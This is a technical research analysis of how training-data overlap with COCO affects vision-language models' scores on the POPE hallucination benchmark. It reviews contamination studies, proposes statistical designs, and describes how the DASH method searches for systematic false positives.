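| GQA | about half of its images, from both 2014 splits | about 140 |

The rows overlap, so the combined number is around 200 to 240. This estimate assumes that LLaVA-1.5's developers didn't filter the Visual Genome images to avoid COCO's validation set. A search for COCO file names would miss most of the overlap because Visual Genome gives its images new numbers. Finding these images requires Visual Genome's metadata, which lists the matching COCO number where there is one.

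InstructBLIP probably trained on more of POPE's images. It starts from BLIP-2, which trained on image-caption pairs from COCO, Visual Genome and the web. The BLIP paper lists about 113,000 COCO images, which is the size of the captioning split with the leftover images included. That suggests the training data contained about 377 of POPE's images, each with its five human-written captions. Visual Genome would add a few dozen more.

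ShareGPT4V's pretraining data contains about 1.2 million images with long descriptions written by an automatic captioner. Around 118,000 of these images are from COCO, which matches the size of train2017. This is the clearest case of a model using all of train2017, so the expected number of POPE images in its training data is the full 438.

The newer open families are harder to audit. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite the InternVL papers as examples of pretraining on COCO, so InternVL3, from the same developers, probably trained on many of the photographs too. Qwen3-VL's developers describe their training data by type and purpose but don't list every dataset. Both families' weights are downloadable, but they don't show which photographs the developers used.

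A method can also avoid overlap in its own training but start from a model that has already trained on the test images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* trains a projector on 5,000 examples from LLaVA-150k and computes CHAIR on 5,000 COCO images chosen to exclude the training images. But the test images come from COCO's 2014 training set, the likely source of the rest of LLaVA-150k. If the starting model had already trained on all of LLaVA-150k, its training data would have included many of the test images.

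### What a model sees along with the photograph

Ramos and colleagues distinguish "image-only leakage", in which the training data includes a test image without its annotations, from "full leakage", in which it includes both. A finer division makes sense for POPE because its answers come from object labels that also appear, in part, in captions and questions. The table ranks the kinds of exposure from weakest to strongest.

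| Exposure | Typical source | What the model could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Training a vision encoder without text | What the scene looks like |
| Image with a caption | COCO captions, web text, ShareGPT4V descriptions | The objects that the writer mentioned |
| Image with object labels | Visual Genome, or conversations written from COCO's boxes | Much of POPE's answer key, including its mistakes |
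| Image with a question like POPE's | Yes/no questions from VQAv2's validation set | The answer to almost the same question |

The order is a matter of judgement, and the steps aren't equally large. A long machine-written caption may name more objects than a few Visual Genome regions. How often the photograph appears in training also matters, as does whether it appears early in pretraining or in the final round of instruction tuning.

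Direct evidence shows that image classifiers can memorise a picture's label along with the picture. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with identical copies in the training set, 778 of them under a different label there. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was right on only 29% of the images with conflicting labels, compared with 80% overall. It was right on all 11 images whose labels agreed. That is a very small sample, but the errors on the other 778 are hard to explain unless the classifier had learned their training labels.

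POPE uses COCO's labels, so memorising them could only help a model's score, even on questions where COCO is wrong. But a model can learn from train2014 alone, without seeing any of POPE's photographs, that COCO's annotators call a scooter a motorcycle. Removing POPE's 500 images from the training data would not prevent this. Training on VQAv2 also gave LLaVA-1.5 many examples of yes/no questions, even if all of them were about other photographs.

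Whether any of this makes a model hallucinate less on the photographs it has seen is a separate empirical question.

### The A-OKVQA and GQA versions

Many papers report POPE results on images from A-OKVQA and GQA as well as COCO. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual set-up, with 500 images from each dataset's validation set and 27,000 questions in total. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports that its method beats an earlier one by 1.02% on COCO, 4.51% on A-OKVQA and 2.65% on GQA. However, the three datasets are not independent collections of photographs.

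The A-OKVQA version of POPE isn't independent of the original, because A-OKVQA took all of its photographs from COCO. POPE replaces A-OKVQA's questions with its usual "Is there a…?", so only the images differ from the original POPE. If the sample follows A-OKVQA's own validation split, its photographs are from val2017 and therefore outside train2017. The A-OKVQA version would then be a cleaner test than the original POPE for a model like ShareGPT4V, although about 40% of its images could still be in another model's training data through Visual Genome.

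POPE's GQA version includes photographs from outside COCO, because GQA uses Visual Genome's images and about half of those are not in COCO. But LLaVA-1.5 trains on about 80% of Visual Genome's images, with descriptions of particular regions. Unless its developers left out GQA's validation images, around 400 of the 500 photographs in POPE's GQA version are in its training data. The GQA version may therefore overlap more with LLaVA-1.5's training data than the original POPE does.

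### Copies on the web

COCO's photographs came from Flickr, and copies of some of them are in the web collections that developers use to train vision encoders. Ramos and colleagues compared COCO's 2014 test and validation images with LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and reported that 4.59% of COCO's test samples were also in LAION. At that rate, about 23 of POPE's photographs would be in LAION.

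This is probably an undercount. Their method turns each image into a vector with CLIP, a vision encoder, and counts two images as near-identical if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.95. They set the threshold high to avoid false matches. When they tested the method on photographs they had cropped, rotated or recoloured, it detected only 16% of the copies.

The reported share also varies greatly between collections. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that 1,648 of about 8,000 COCO images, or about 21%, have near-duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. At that rate, about 100 of POPE's photographs would have near-duplicates there. The two studies detected duplicates differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between the collections.

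Even photographs in val2017 can closely resemble photographs in train2017. For the 2014 splits, COCO's creators removed near-duplicates and kept pictures taken by the same photographer on the same day in one split. The 2017 reshuffling may have separated photographs they had kept together. Ramos and colleagues found near-identical pictures in COCO's other splits for about 3% of val2017, compared with under 1.4% for the COCO test sets.

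CLIP is also the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5. OpenAI never released the 400 million images it used to train CLIP. It searched them for copies of test images but could not check how many copies its detector missed, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). So even when a model's instruction mixture is fully published, nobody outside OpenAI can count how many of POPE's images its CLIP encoder was trained on. When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders cannot count POPE's images at any stage of training, and if the developer does not mention COCO, that is not evidence that the photographs were absent.

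### What membership inference can add

A membership-inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. In *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose one that needs only the image. They blur the photograph, pass the original and the blurred version through the vision encoder and projector, and compare the resulting vectors patch by patch. They expect a model trained on the photograph to fill in some of the lost detail, which would make the two sets of vectors more alike. If the vectors aren't accessible, as with most commercial models, they ask the model the same question about both versions and compare its answers.

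On LLaVA-1.5-7B, comparing vectors gave an AUC of 0.881 and comparing answers gave 0.652. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of outside images would catch about half of the training images when comparing vectors and about 14% when comparing answers. Neither method is accurate enough to determine whether a particular POPE photograph was in the training data.

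It is also doubtful that the 0.881 measures exposure to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The training images are COCO photographs, while the outside images were uploaded to Flickr in 2024. Ten years of changes in cameras and image processing could affect how a photograph responds to blurring. LLaVA-1.5's training also leaves the CLIP encoder unchanged, so any difference in the vectors must come from the small projector, CLIP's earlier training or the photographs themselves.

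COCO's 2014 and 2017 splits offer a better comparison. The 5,000 images in val2017 and the 35,504 that moved to train2017 were all in the same validation set in 2014, with the same sources and annotators. If a model gives the moved images clearly higher scores, its developers very likely trained on train2017. Averaging over many images makes even a weak test useful. With an AUC of 0.652, the two groups would differ by about four standard errors within POPE's 500 images alone, though the AUC would probably be lower without the difference in age.

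Such a comparison could show that a model trained on the folder, but not which photographs it trained on or whether they came with captions, labels or questions. Equal scores could mean either that the developers never used the moved images or that the test was too weak to detect their use.

### Removing the overlap on purpose

Some researchers have removed overlapping images before training. *RELAY* (2026), which trains encoders on captioned photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, holds out all 5,000 val2017 images for testing and another 5,000 from the 2017 training images for development. It then excludes from training any image that has the same original Flickr photo number as a held-out image, even if the two are in different datasets, or that is an identical file, detected by comparing SHA-256 hashes.

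The training pool has 113,280 COCO images. Subtracting the 5,000 development images from train2017 leaves 113,287, so the hash filter removed only seven more. But changing a single pixel gives a file a different hash, and the study doesn't look for near-duplicates by appearance. The filter also can't affect what an encoder learned before the study began.

Dropping the overlapping test images takes less work than changing the training data. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) did this for a model trained on public web collections. An automatic search found 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417 test images, and the study re-scored the models without those 15.

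Removing the photographs in train2017 would eliminate most of POPE. About 62 photographs would remain, with 186 "no" questions in each split. Only about 14 of Ovis2-8B's 114 false positives on the corrected adversarial split would be left to study.

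## Do models hallucinate less on images they were trained on?

Nobody has shown that training on a COCO photograph makes a model hallucinate much less, or much more, on that photograph. In the most direct comparison using POPE-style questions, a model did worse on photographs it was trained on, but the comparison covers only that model and gives no numbers. Experiments with other kinds of questions suggest that training on a test item improves a model's answers about the original picture but worsens them if the picture is edited.

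### Why training could help or hurt

Suppose a model was trained on a photograph of a woman and a girl looking at a laptop, with captions that mention the laptop. Remembering those captions would help the model correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the photograph shows a laptop. It would help less with correctly answering "no" about a television, because captions rarely list what is absent. Memory should therefore mostly help a model find objects that are present. It could also prevent some false positives, especially if the training data included a full list of objects or a similar yes/no question.

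If someone covers the laptop in the photograph and asks about it again, the remembered captions still favor "yes", which is now wrong. Remembering the captions can therefore raise a model's score on the original photograph and lower it on the altered one.

A model can also make this mistake without having memorised the photograph. If thousands of training images show laptops in front of people at tables, the model may report a laptop in other scenes of people at tables, even when none is there. This association also comes from training data, but it should affect unseen photographs about as much as seen ones. Low scores on altered training images are therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the model is also tested on a comparable set of unseen images.

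### POPEv2

Li, Zhou and colleagues built POPEv2 to test models on photographs they had probably trained on. In each of 500 train2017 images, they chose one object that takes up 5% to 25% of the picture and covered its bounding box with a black patch. If several objects qualified, they chose the one whose category was rarest in the set so far. Human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The model answers the same question, such as "Is there a laptop in the image?", for both the original photograph and the patched one. This gives 1,000 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half and "no" for the other half.

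The table gives the results for eight of the eleven models they tested. The false positives are out of 500.

| Model | Recall | TNR | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 255 | 77.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | 245 | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 169 | 81.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | 179 | 76.9% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | 174 | 78.5% |
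| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 29 | 91.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 111 | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 179 | 82.1% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B reports the covered object in just over half of the patched photographs. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the two InternVL2 models and Qwen2-VL-72B are roughly level, because with 500 questions, a true negative rate (TNR) near 65% has a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points.

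The Qwen2-VL results are odd, because the largest model hallucinates about six times as often as the smallest. Some of this is a greater readiness to answer "yes", since the 2B model also overlooks more objects. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates this readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of photograph apart:

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{TNR})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. The result is 2.8 for the 2B model, 2.5 for the 7B model and 2.0 for the 72B model, compared with 1.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. So the largest Qwen2-VL really is worse at this task than the two smaller ones. This may be because it remembers more of its training images or is better at working out what someone has hidden. Its developers may also not have trained it on all of these photographs.

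All of POPEv2's "no" questions are about patched photographs, so the benchmark can't measure false positives on unaltered training images. It is therefore a poor guide to whether training overlap distorts scores on ordinary POPE. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores an F1 of 77.6% on POPE's adversarial split, almost the same as on POPEv2.

The black patch also looks unnatural in a photograph, and it has the size, shape and position of the object's bounding box. The question then names a likely candidate for what is behind it. If the patch is on a table, "yes, there is a laptop" is a sensible guess about the scene, though it's the wrong answer about what is visible. The annotators confirmed that nobody could see the object, but we don't know how many people would answer "no" if asked without preparation. A human score on the patched images would help measure this.

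LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which can process images at a higher resolution than LLaVA-1.5-7B, has a TNR 17 points higher. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but it suggests that poor vision also causes some of LLaVA-1.5's errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the output head, based on a probing experiment.

### The comparison with unseen photographs

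Li, Zhou and colleagues then applied the same procedure to val2017 photographs and tested LLaVA-1.5 on them. Its F1 was higher than on the training photographs. This is the most direct evidence on the question because both groups contain the same kind of patch, so a tendency to guess at hidden objects should lower both scores about equally.

The result appears only as a chart in the preprint's appendix, and the text doesn't give the two scores or the number of val2017 images. If that set also had 500 photographs, and the original and patched questions were independent, F1 would have to differ by about 2.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A higher F1 also doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. If LLaVA-1.5-7B found every object in the original photographs but still reported the covered ones just as often, its F1 would rise from 77.4% to 79.7%. Separate recall and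 TNR figures would show whether hallucinations had decreased.

Both groups also probably mix seen and unseen images. Former validation images make up 30% of train2017, and LLaVA-1.5's instruction data seems to lack more than half of them. It also seems to include a third or more of val2017 through Visual Genome. By these rough estimates, LLaVA-1.5 trained on about 85% of the "seen" group and 35% to 40% of the "unseen" group. If training on an image changes the error rate, the comparison would show only about half of the change. A real effect would therefore be harder to detect, and the reported difference, if it isn't noise, could be an underestimate.

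The version that Li, Zhou and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same results table as the preprint, and its abstract still claims that models "hallucinate more frequently on images seen during training". But the val2017 comparison is in the supplementary material, so the main text reports low scores on altered training photographs without anything to compare them with. The claim also covers VLMs in general, but the comparison includes only LLaVA-1.5.

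For the preprint's other piece of evidence, Li, Zhou and colleagues took captioning examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data, had the model write new captions for the same images and scored both sets with CHAIR. The model's captions had many hallucinated objects, while the training captions had almost none. The researchers collected from such data 12,000 hallucinated captions for the LLaVA-1.5 models, to use in Obliviate, their method for making a model unlearn hallucinations.

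This is good evidence that training on a photograph with an accurate description doesn't prevent a model from hallucinating about it later. It doesn't show that training increased hallucination, because the comparison includes no captions for unseen photographs. The training captions were also bound to score well, because GPT-4 wrote them from the same COCO annotations that CHAIR checks against.

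Other comparisons mostly suggest the opposite. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, found that most models did slightly better on images from their source datasets' training splits. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its COCO experiments on 5,000 validation images from Objects365, another labelled photo collection, and reports that VLMs tend to hallucinate more there. Training on COCO could explain this difference, but so could harder scenes or less familiar object names in Objects365.

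### What happens when researchers add test items to the training data

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by deliberately training a model on test items. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on multiple-choice questions that require looking at an image, then tested them on edited versions of the images. For each edit, they picked a different answer at random, had GPT-4o describe a scene in which it would be correct, and used an image generator to redraw the picture with the same overall layout. For example, a road sign might show a speed limit of 45 instead of 35. They discarded edits that left the question without a clear answer.

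They also used NaturalBench, which has pairs of real photographs that need different answers. The table gives the accuracy of two models on three tests, before and after training on the original images with their questions and answers. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and test | Training on the test items | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar | None | 62.0% | 78.2% |
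| | One epoch | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| | Three epochs | 96.0% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NaturalBench | None | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| | One epoch | 81.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA | None | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| | One epoch, mixed into the full instruction data | 51.8% | 50.0% |

The first two tests support both expectations, since training on the test items raised scores on the original images and lowered them on the altered ones. The edited MMStar images are easier than the originals because the generator often makes the important detail more prominent. That doesn't explain the fall from 78.2% to 63.6%, since both scores come from the same edited images. The NaturalBench result shows that the effect isn't limited to generated images.

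The last two rows are closer to what happened with POPE's photographs. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one epoch, so the test items were a tiny part of the training data. The model's score on the original images didn't improve. On the altered images, it got 28 fewer of the 440 questions right. This is borderline evidence of harm, since chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen.

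Here the model trained on the exact question and answer, whereas POPE's photographs normally appear in training data with captions or questions about something else. Any effect on POPE scores is therefore likely to be smaller, except perhaps for photographs that appear in several datasets.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, looked for signs of exposure to COCO in existing models. Their method, MM-Detect, has two tests. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the answers and checks whether accuracy falls. For captions, it hides a keyword, shows the model the image and asks for the missing word. It then translates the caption into Chinese and back into English, hides a keyword in the new version and repeats the question. A model that remembers the original wording should do worse on the new one. The main score is the change in accuracy:

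$$\Delta = \text{accuracy after rewording} - \text{accuracy before rewording}$$

To check the method, they added 1,000 validation items from NoCaps, another captioning dataset, to LLaVA-1.5's training data. Accuracy on the original captions rose from 33.0% to as much as 38.7%, and Δ fell from −0.9 to −6.1 points in the clearest case.

Their COCO experiment is more relevant here. They trained one copy of LLaVA-1.5 with COCO's training captions and one without, then tested both on captions from the validation set. The copy trained without COCO captions scored 32.5% on the original captions and 31.9% on the reworded ones. The copy trained with them scored 34.9% on the reworded captions with a Δ of −3.2, which implies 38.1% on the originals. It did better even though its added data came from a different split. At least some of the gain probably came from learning how COCO's annotators write and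 what they mention, which would help on any COCO photograph.

Δ is a noisy measure. Song and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,000 COCO validation captions. The released LLaVA-1.5-7B had a Δ of −0.6, the same as their copy trained without COCO captions. After the rewording, 190 of the released model's answers changed from right to wrong and 184 from wrong to right, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points around its Δ. GPT-4o had the largest fall on COCO, at −3.7, which still isn't clearly different from zero. Yet Song and colleagues class any fall of more than 1.1 points on a caption dataset as at least minor leakage.

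Park and colleagues raise a different objection, that a fall in accuracy on this type of test can come from visual artefacts or a biased sample as well as from memorisation. The same objection applies to POPEv2's black patches. MM-Detect also tests memory for the words of a caption, and a model could have memorised those words perfectly and still report a bench that isn't in the image.

### What POPE's own photographs could show

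About 438 of POPE's 500 photographs are in train2017 and about 62 are in val2017. For a model like ShareGPT4V, which seems to have trained on all of train2017, these two groups already separate seen from unseen images. Both groups come from the 2014 validation set, use questions built by the same rules, and contain no edited pictures.

The unseen group would have about 372 questions in each split, 186 of them about absent objects. With *n*₁ questions about unseen photographs and *n*₂ about seen ones, the standard error of the difference in scores is

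$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

As before, *m* is the number of questions per image and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same image. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

| Measure | Unseen questions | Seen questions | Assumed score | Detectable difference, ρ = 0 | Detectable difference, ρ = 0.1 |
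|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 372 | 2,628 | 90% | 4.7 points | 5.7 points |
| TNR | 186 | 1,314 | 92% | 6.0 points | 6.5 points |

If the model hallucinated on 8% of questions about absent objects in seen photographs, the comparison would be likely to detect a difference only if the rate for unseen photographs were about 14% or higher. Finding no difference would therefore be only weak evidence that the rates are the same. Combining the "no" questions from all three splits would lower the detectable difference, but only to about 4.6 percentage points with ρ = 0.1.

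This comparison would be almost useless for LLaVA-1.5, which by the earlier estimates trained on nearly half of the 438 photographs and over a third of the 62. A researcher would need to check the training files for each photograph.

A better test would use new POPE questions for all 5,000 val2017 photographs and for 5,000 of the photographs that moved to train2017. With 15,000 "no" questions in each group, it could detect a difference of about one point in TNR, even with ρ = 0.1. People would still have to check a sample of the answers, because a model that memorised COCO's labels could be marked correct for repeating the annotators' mistakes on photographs it was trained on. The comparison also assumes that COCO's organisers chose the val2017 photographs roughly at random.

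### An experiment that separates exposure from difficulty

In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign the photographs a model trains on. They could collect a few thousand photographs that are absent from the model's instruction data, divide them at random into sets A and B, and train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint. One copy would train on set A with its captions and the other on set B with its captions, and the rest of their training data would be identical. Both copies would then answer the same questions about all the photographs.

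Let *T*ₐ(B) be the TNR on set B of the copy that trained on set A, with the other three scores named in the same way. The effect of exposure is

$$E = \frac{T_A(A) - T_B(A) + T_B(B) - T_A(B)}{2}$$

For example, suppose the copy that trained on A scores 90% on A and 92% on B, while the other copy scores 88% on A and 94% on B. Each copy scores two points higher on its own photographs than the other copy does, so the formula gives *E* = 2. Because set A is harder, the first copy's scores alone would suggest that training lowered its score by two points. The formula also cancels out any general tendency of one copy to answer "yes" more often than the other.

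The researchers would calculate *E* separately for the original photographs and for versions with an object removed. If memory works as it did in Park and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, *E* should be positive for the originals and negative for the altered versions. If the errors come from general associations, *E* should be near zero for both.

Black patches would need a further control. The researchers could put a patch of the same size over an empty part of the background and ask about a plausible object that was never in the photograph. If the model answered "yes" more often than it did without the patch, that would mean it was guessing at what the patch hides. This control would require no training, and anyone could already run it on the models in the POPEv2 table.

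With 2,000 photographs and three "no" questions about each, the estimate of *E* would be fairly precise. If the two copies gave different answers to 5% of the questions, an effect of just under one percentage point would be detectable, ignoring correlation between questions about the same image. Training results also vary by chance, so each copy would need to be trained several times with different random seeds. Training further copies on the photographs more often, or with object labels or yes/no questions instead of captions, could show how much exposure it takes to change the answers.

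The compute needed shouldn't be prohibitive, since Park and colleagues already trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its full instruction mixture for their RealWorldQA test. The vision encoder may already have been trained on some of the photographs. Both copies would share that encoder, so this earlier exposure wouldn't favour either set, but it could make the measured effect smaller. Using photographs taken after the encoder was trained would avoid this.

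## How can the remaining failures of strong models be found?

Researchers can collect false positives from a strong model by filtering the errors it makes on POPE or by searching a much larger set of images for new ones. Filtering leaves at most one or two hundred genuine errors. Searching yields many thousands, but the search procedure over-represents some kinds of error and misses others.

### Filtering the errors on POPE

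Filtering requires the model's answer to each question, but most papers publish only totals. One exception is Stanford AIMS Lab's *MARINE*, a web page with LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies to 3,500 POPE questions and caption prompts. It also has the model's replies with MARINE, a technique for tying answers more closely to the image. In one reply, the model reports a backpack and adds that "the man and woman are wearing it while skiing". POPE's answer is "no", but the model still answers "yes" with MARINE. However, skiers often wear backpacks, and COCO's annotators sometimes missed small objects, so someone has to check the photograph before calling this a hallucination.

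Checking a model's apparent errors against the images can eliminate about half of them. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 137 false positives that PaliGemma-3B gave on POPE's 4,500 "no" questions. The object was present in 35 cases and its presence was debatable in 31, which leaves 71 genuine errors.

RePOPE's corrected labels can be used the same way for any model, and they reveal model errors that POPE's wrong "yes" labels had hidden. The false-positive counts that Neuhaus and Hein give for each split put an upper limit on the number of different failures a model can have across the three splits.

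| Model | Total over the three corrected splits | Different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 232 | 114 to 186 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 180 | 85 to 138 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 159 | 71 to 113 |

The lower limit is the count for the adversarial split, which has the most errors. The upper limit excludes errors that must be repeats. For Ovis2-8B, at least 23 errors recur in all three splits, so at least 46 of the 232 errors are repeats. The true number is probably well below the upper limit, because the popular and adversarial splits also share some "no" questions.

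Some of these errors will disappear if the researcher rewords the question. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about absent objects. It gets 400 wrong however they are worded, and it has a 2% chance of getting each of the others wrong under any one wording. A single wording would then produce about 592 errors, about a third of them flukes. If the researcher asks again with a second wording and keeps only the repeated errors, the 400 stable ones remain along with about four flukes. In practice more flukes would survive, because similar wordings tend to cause similar errors.

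Augustin and colleagues tried eleven wordings of the question on images that had already fooled three models. On average, the models repeated 69% to 84% of their errors when the wording changed, depending on the model and how the researchers had found the images. PaliGemma-3B was the least consistent. It repeated 86% to 89% of its errors with "Does this image have a OBJ?", where OBJ stands for the object's name, but only 28% to 35% with "Is OBJ in the image?", probably because its developers had trained it on that wording.

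Requiring an error to appear under every wording would discard most of PaliGemma's failures because of one familiar prompt. Requiring it under, say, four of five wordings seems more sensible. The discarded cases are also useful. When the model answers the same image correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, comparing the activations could show how the wording changes the answer.

### Using the scores behind the answers

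A model's yes/no answer hides how close it came to giving the other one. The margin between the two logits keeps that information:

$$M = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}} \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

Here *P*(yes) is the probability of "yes" if the model can only choose between "yes" and "no". A margin of 0.2 gives a *P*(yes) of 55%, and −0.2 gives 45%. For a question about an absent object, POPE counts the first as a hallucination and the second as a success, although the model is in nearly the same state in both cases.

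Questions with margins just below zero are near-failures, and a strong model should have plenty of them. Ovis2-8B gives 114 false positives on the 1,497 "no" questions of the corrected adversarial split. If its margins on those questions followed a bell curve, about 150 more questions would lie within half a standard deviation below zero, and including them would more than double the number of cases. Anyone who can run the model can record the actual margins instead of assuming a bell curve.

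Measuring margins also makes patching more sensitive. If copying one module's activations lowers the margin from 3 to 1, the answer is still "yes", but the module contributes to the error. Counting only changed answers would miss this contribution.

Augustin and colleagues note, though, that models differ in whether they normally reply "yes", "Yes" or "Yes.", and a margin computed from the wrong form could be meaningless. It also helps to ask the same question with a blank image and subtract that margin from the original one. The difference is the part of the margin that depends on the picture, which distinguishes a model that was misled by a street scene from one that tends to answer "yes" whenever the question mentions a truck.

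A near-failure is still a correct answer, and its cause may differ from that of an outright error. Researchers can therefore use near-failures to find candidate components and reserve the scarce real failures for testing them.

### How many cases a tracing study needs

The number of cases depends on how large an effect the researcher expects and how many components they test. For a patching experiment that measures the change in margin on matched pairs of images,

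$$n \approx \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the average effect, *s* is its standard deviation across pairs, and *z*_α and *z*_β come from the significance level and the desired chance of detecting the effect. The table assumes an 80% chance of detection. A typical language model with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 attention heads, and the last column uses a stricter significance level to allow for testing all of them.

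| Average effect | Pairs for one component chosen in advance | Pairs for a search over 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 31 | 96 |
| A fifth of a standard deviation | 196 | 600 |

Published work fits this range. In the V-SEAM study, Wang and colleagues had fewer than 500 wrong answers to object questions. A fifth of their questions was enough for a related intervention, and that subset would contain fewer than 100 wrong answers. Changing a model's behaviour by training takes far more examples. Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 12,000 hallucinated captions for their unlearning method.

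The activations of a 7-billion-parameter model usually have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separating 114 failures from 114 successes in training would therefore prove nothing by itself. It is better to train the probe to detect the object on thousands of ordinary images and save the failures for testing. If the probe is right on about 80% of the failures, the 95% interval is ±8 percentage points with 100 failures and ±5 with 250.

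Ovis2-8B therefore has enough genuine POPE failures to reveal one strong cause that most of them share. But if a quarter of the errors came from things that look like the object and the rest from typical surroundings, the smaller group would have only 30 to 45 cases, and a search over all the heads needs 96 pairs to detect even a large effect.

### How DASH searches for failures

DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) automatically searches for web images that make a chosen VLM report an absent object. It starts with the name of an object and produces groups of similar images that all cause the same error. Augustin and colleagues use both text written by a language model and images optimised to cause the error as search queries.

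For the text queries, Llama-3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes where the object might normally appear but doesn't. It is instructed not to use any word from the object's name or mention any of the object's parts. Descriptions for a fire truck shouldn't contain "fire" or "truck", and those for a mountain bike shouldn't mention handlebars. The first list sometimes mentions the object anyway, so the model corrects it in response to a second prompt. For "fireboat", this method found pictures of police using water cannons.

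Text queries can only find associations that a language model thinks of. The second method, DASH-OPT, starts from the same descriptions but uses the VLM's own scores to change them. A one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, turns each description into a picture. The generator needs only one step, so the computer can work backwards from the VLM's answer to the generator's inputs and adjust them to make a wrong "yes" more likely. With *C* for those inputs and *q*(*C*) for the picture they produce, the loss is

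$$L(C) = -\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{OBJ} \mid q(C))\bigr)$$

The first part is small when the VLM answers "yes" to the question about the object. The second is small when a separate object detector finds no such object. Without the second part, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object.

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 20% for the first picture and the detector finds nothing, the loss is 1.61. Drawing something close to the real object might raise the VLM's probability to 90% and the detector's to 60%, for a loss of 1.02. If the VLM gives 90% and the detector still finds nothing, the loss is 0.11, so the optimisation moves towards pictures like this.

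The procedure adjusts each picture 25 times and keeps the version with the lowest loss. This takes about 50 seconds per picture for PaliGemma-3B on one A100 GPU, so 50 pictures for each of 380 objects would take about 264 GPU-hours. In one case, the target was "leopard" and the starting description was of cracks in a rock, to which the optimisation added beads. In another, scented lotions on a shelf became a person shopping for bath bombs, which made the VLM report a bathtub.

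DASH uses the generated picture only as a search query. It uses vectors from a CLIP-type encoder to find the closest matches in ReLAION-5B, a collection of several billion web images. It keeps an image if the VLM answers "yes" and the detector, OWLv2, scores no region above 10% for the object. The limit is low so that the detector can catch small and partly hidden objects.

DASH then checks whether the error is systematic. For each image that passes, it retrieves similar images and applies the same two tests to them. If only one picture of bath bombs causes an error, the cause may be an oddity of that picture, but if many similar pictures do too, the failures form a group with something in common. DASH removes near-duplicates during retrieval so that copies of one picture don't count as repeated evidence. Finally, it merges groups whose images look alike according to DreamSim, a measure of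 visual similarity.

### What the search found

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Across 380 objects, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images, an average of about 17 clusters and 830 images per object for each model.

The clusters vary a lot in size. For LLaVA-NeXT built on the Mistral language model, the optimised queries found 40 clusters for "Baumkuchen", a German layered cake, while the text queries found 17. Most of the text-query clusters show German buildings, festivals and crafts. The optimised queries also found fountain pens and wooden kitchen utensils, which a language model would be unlikely to suggest.

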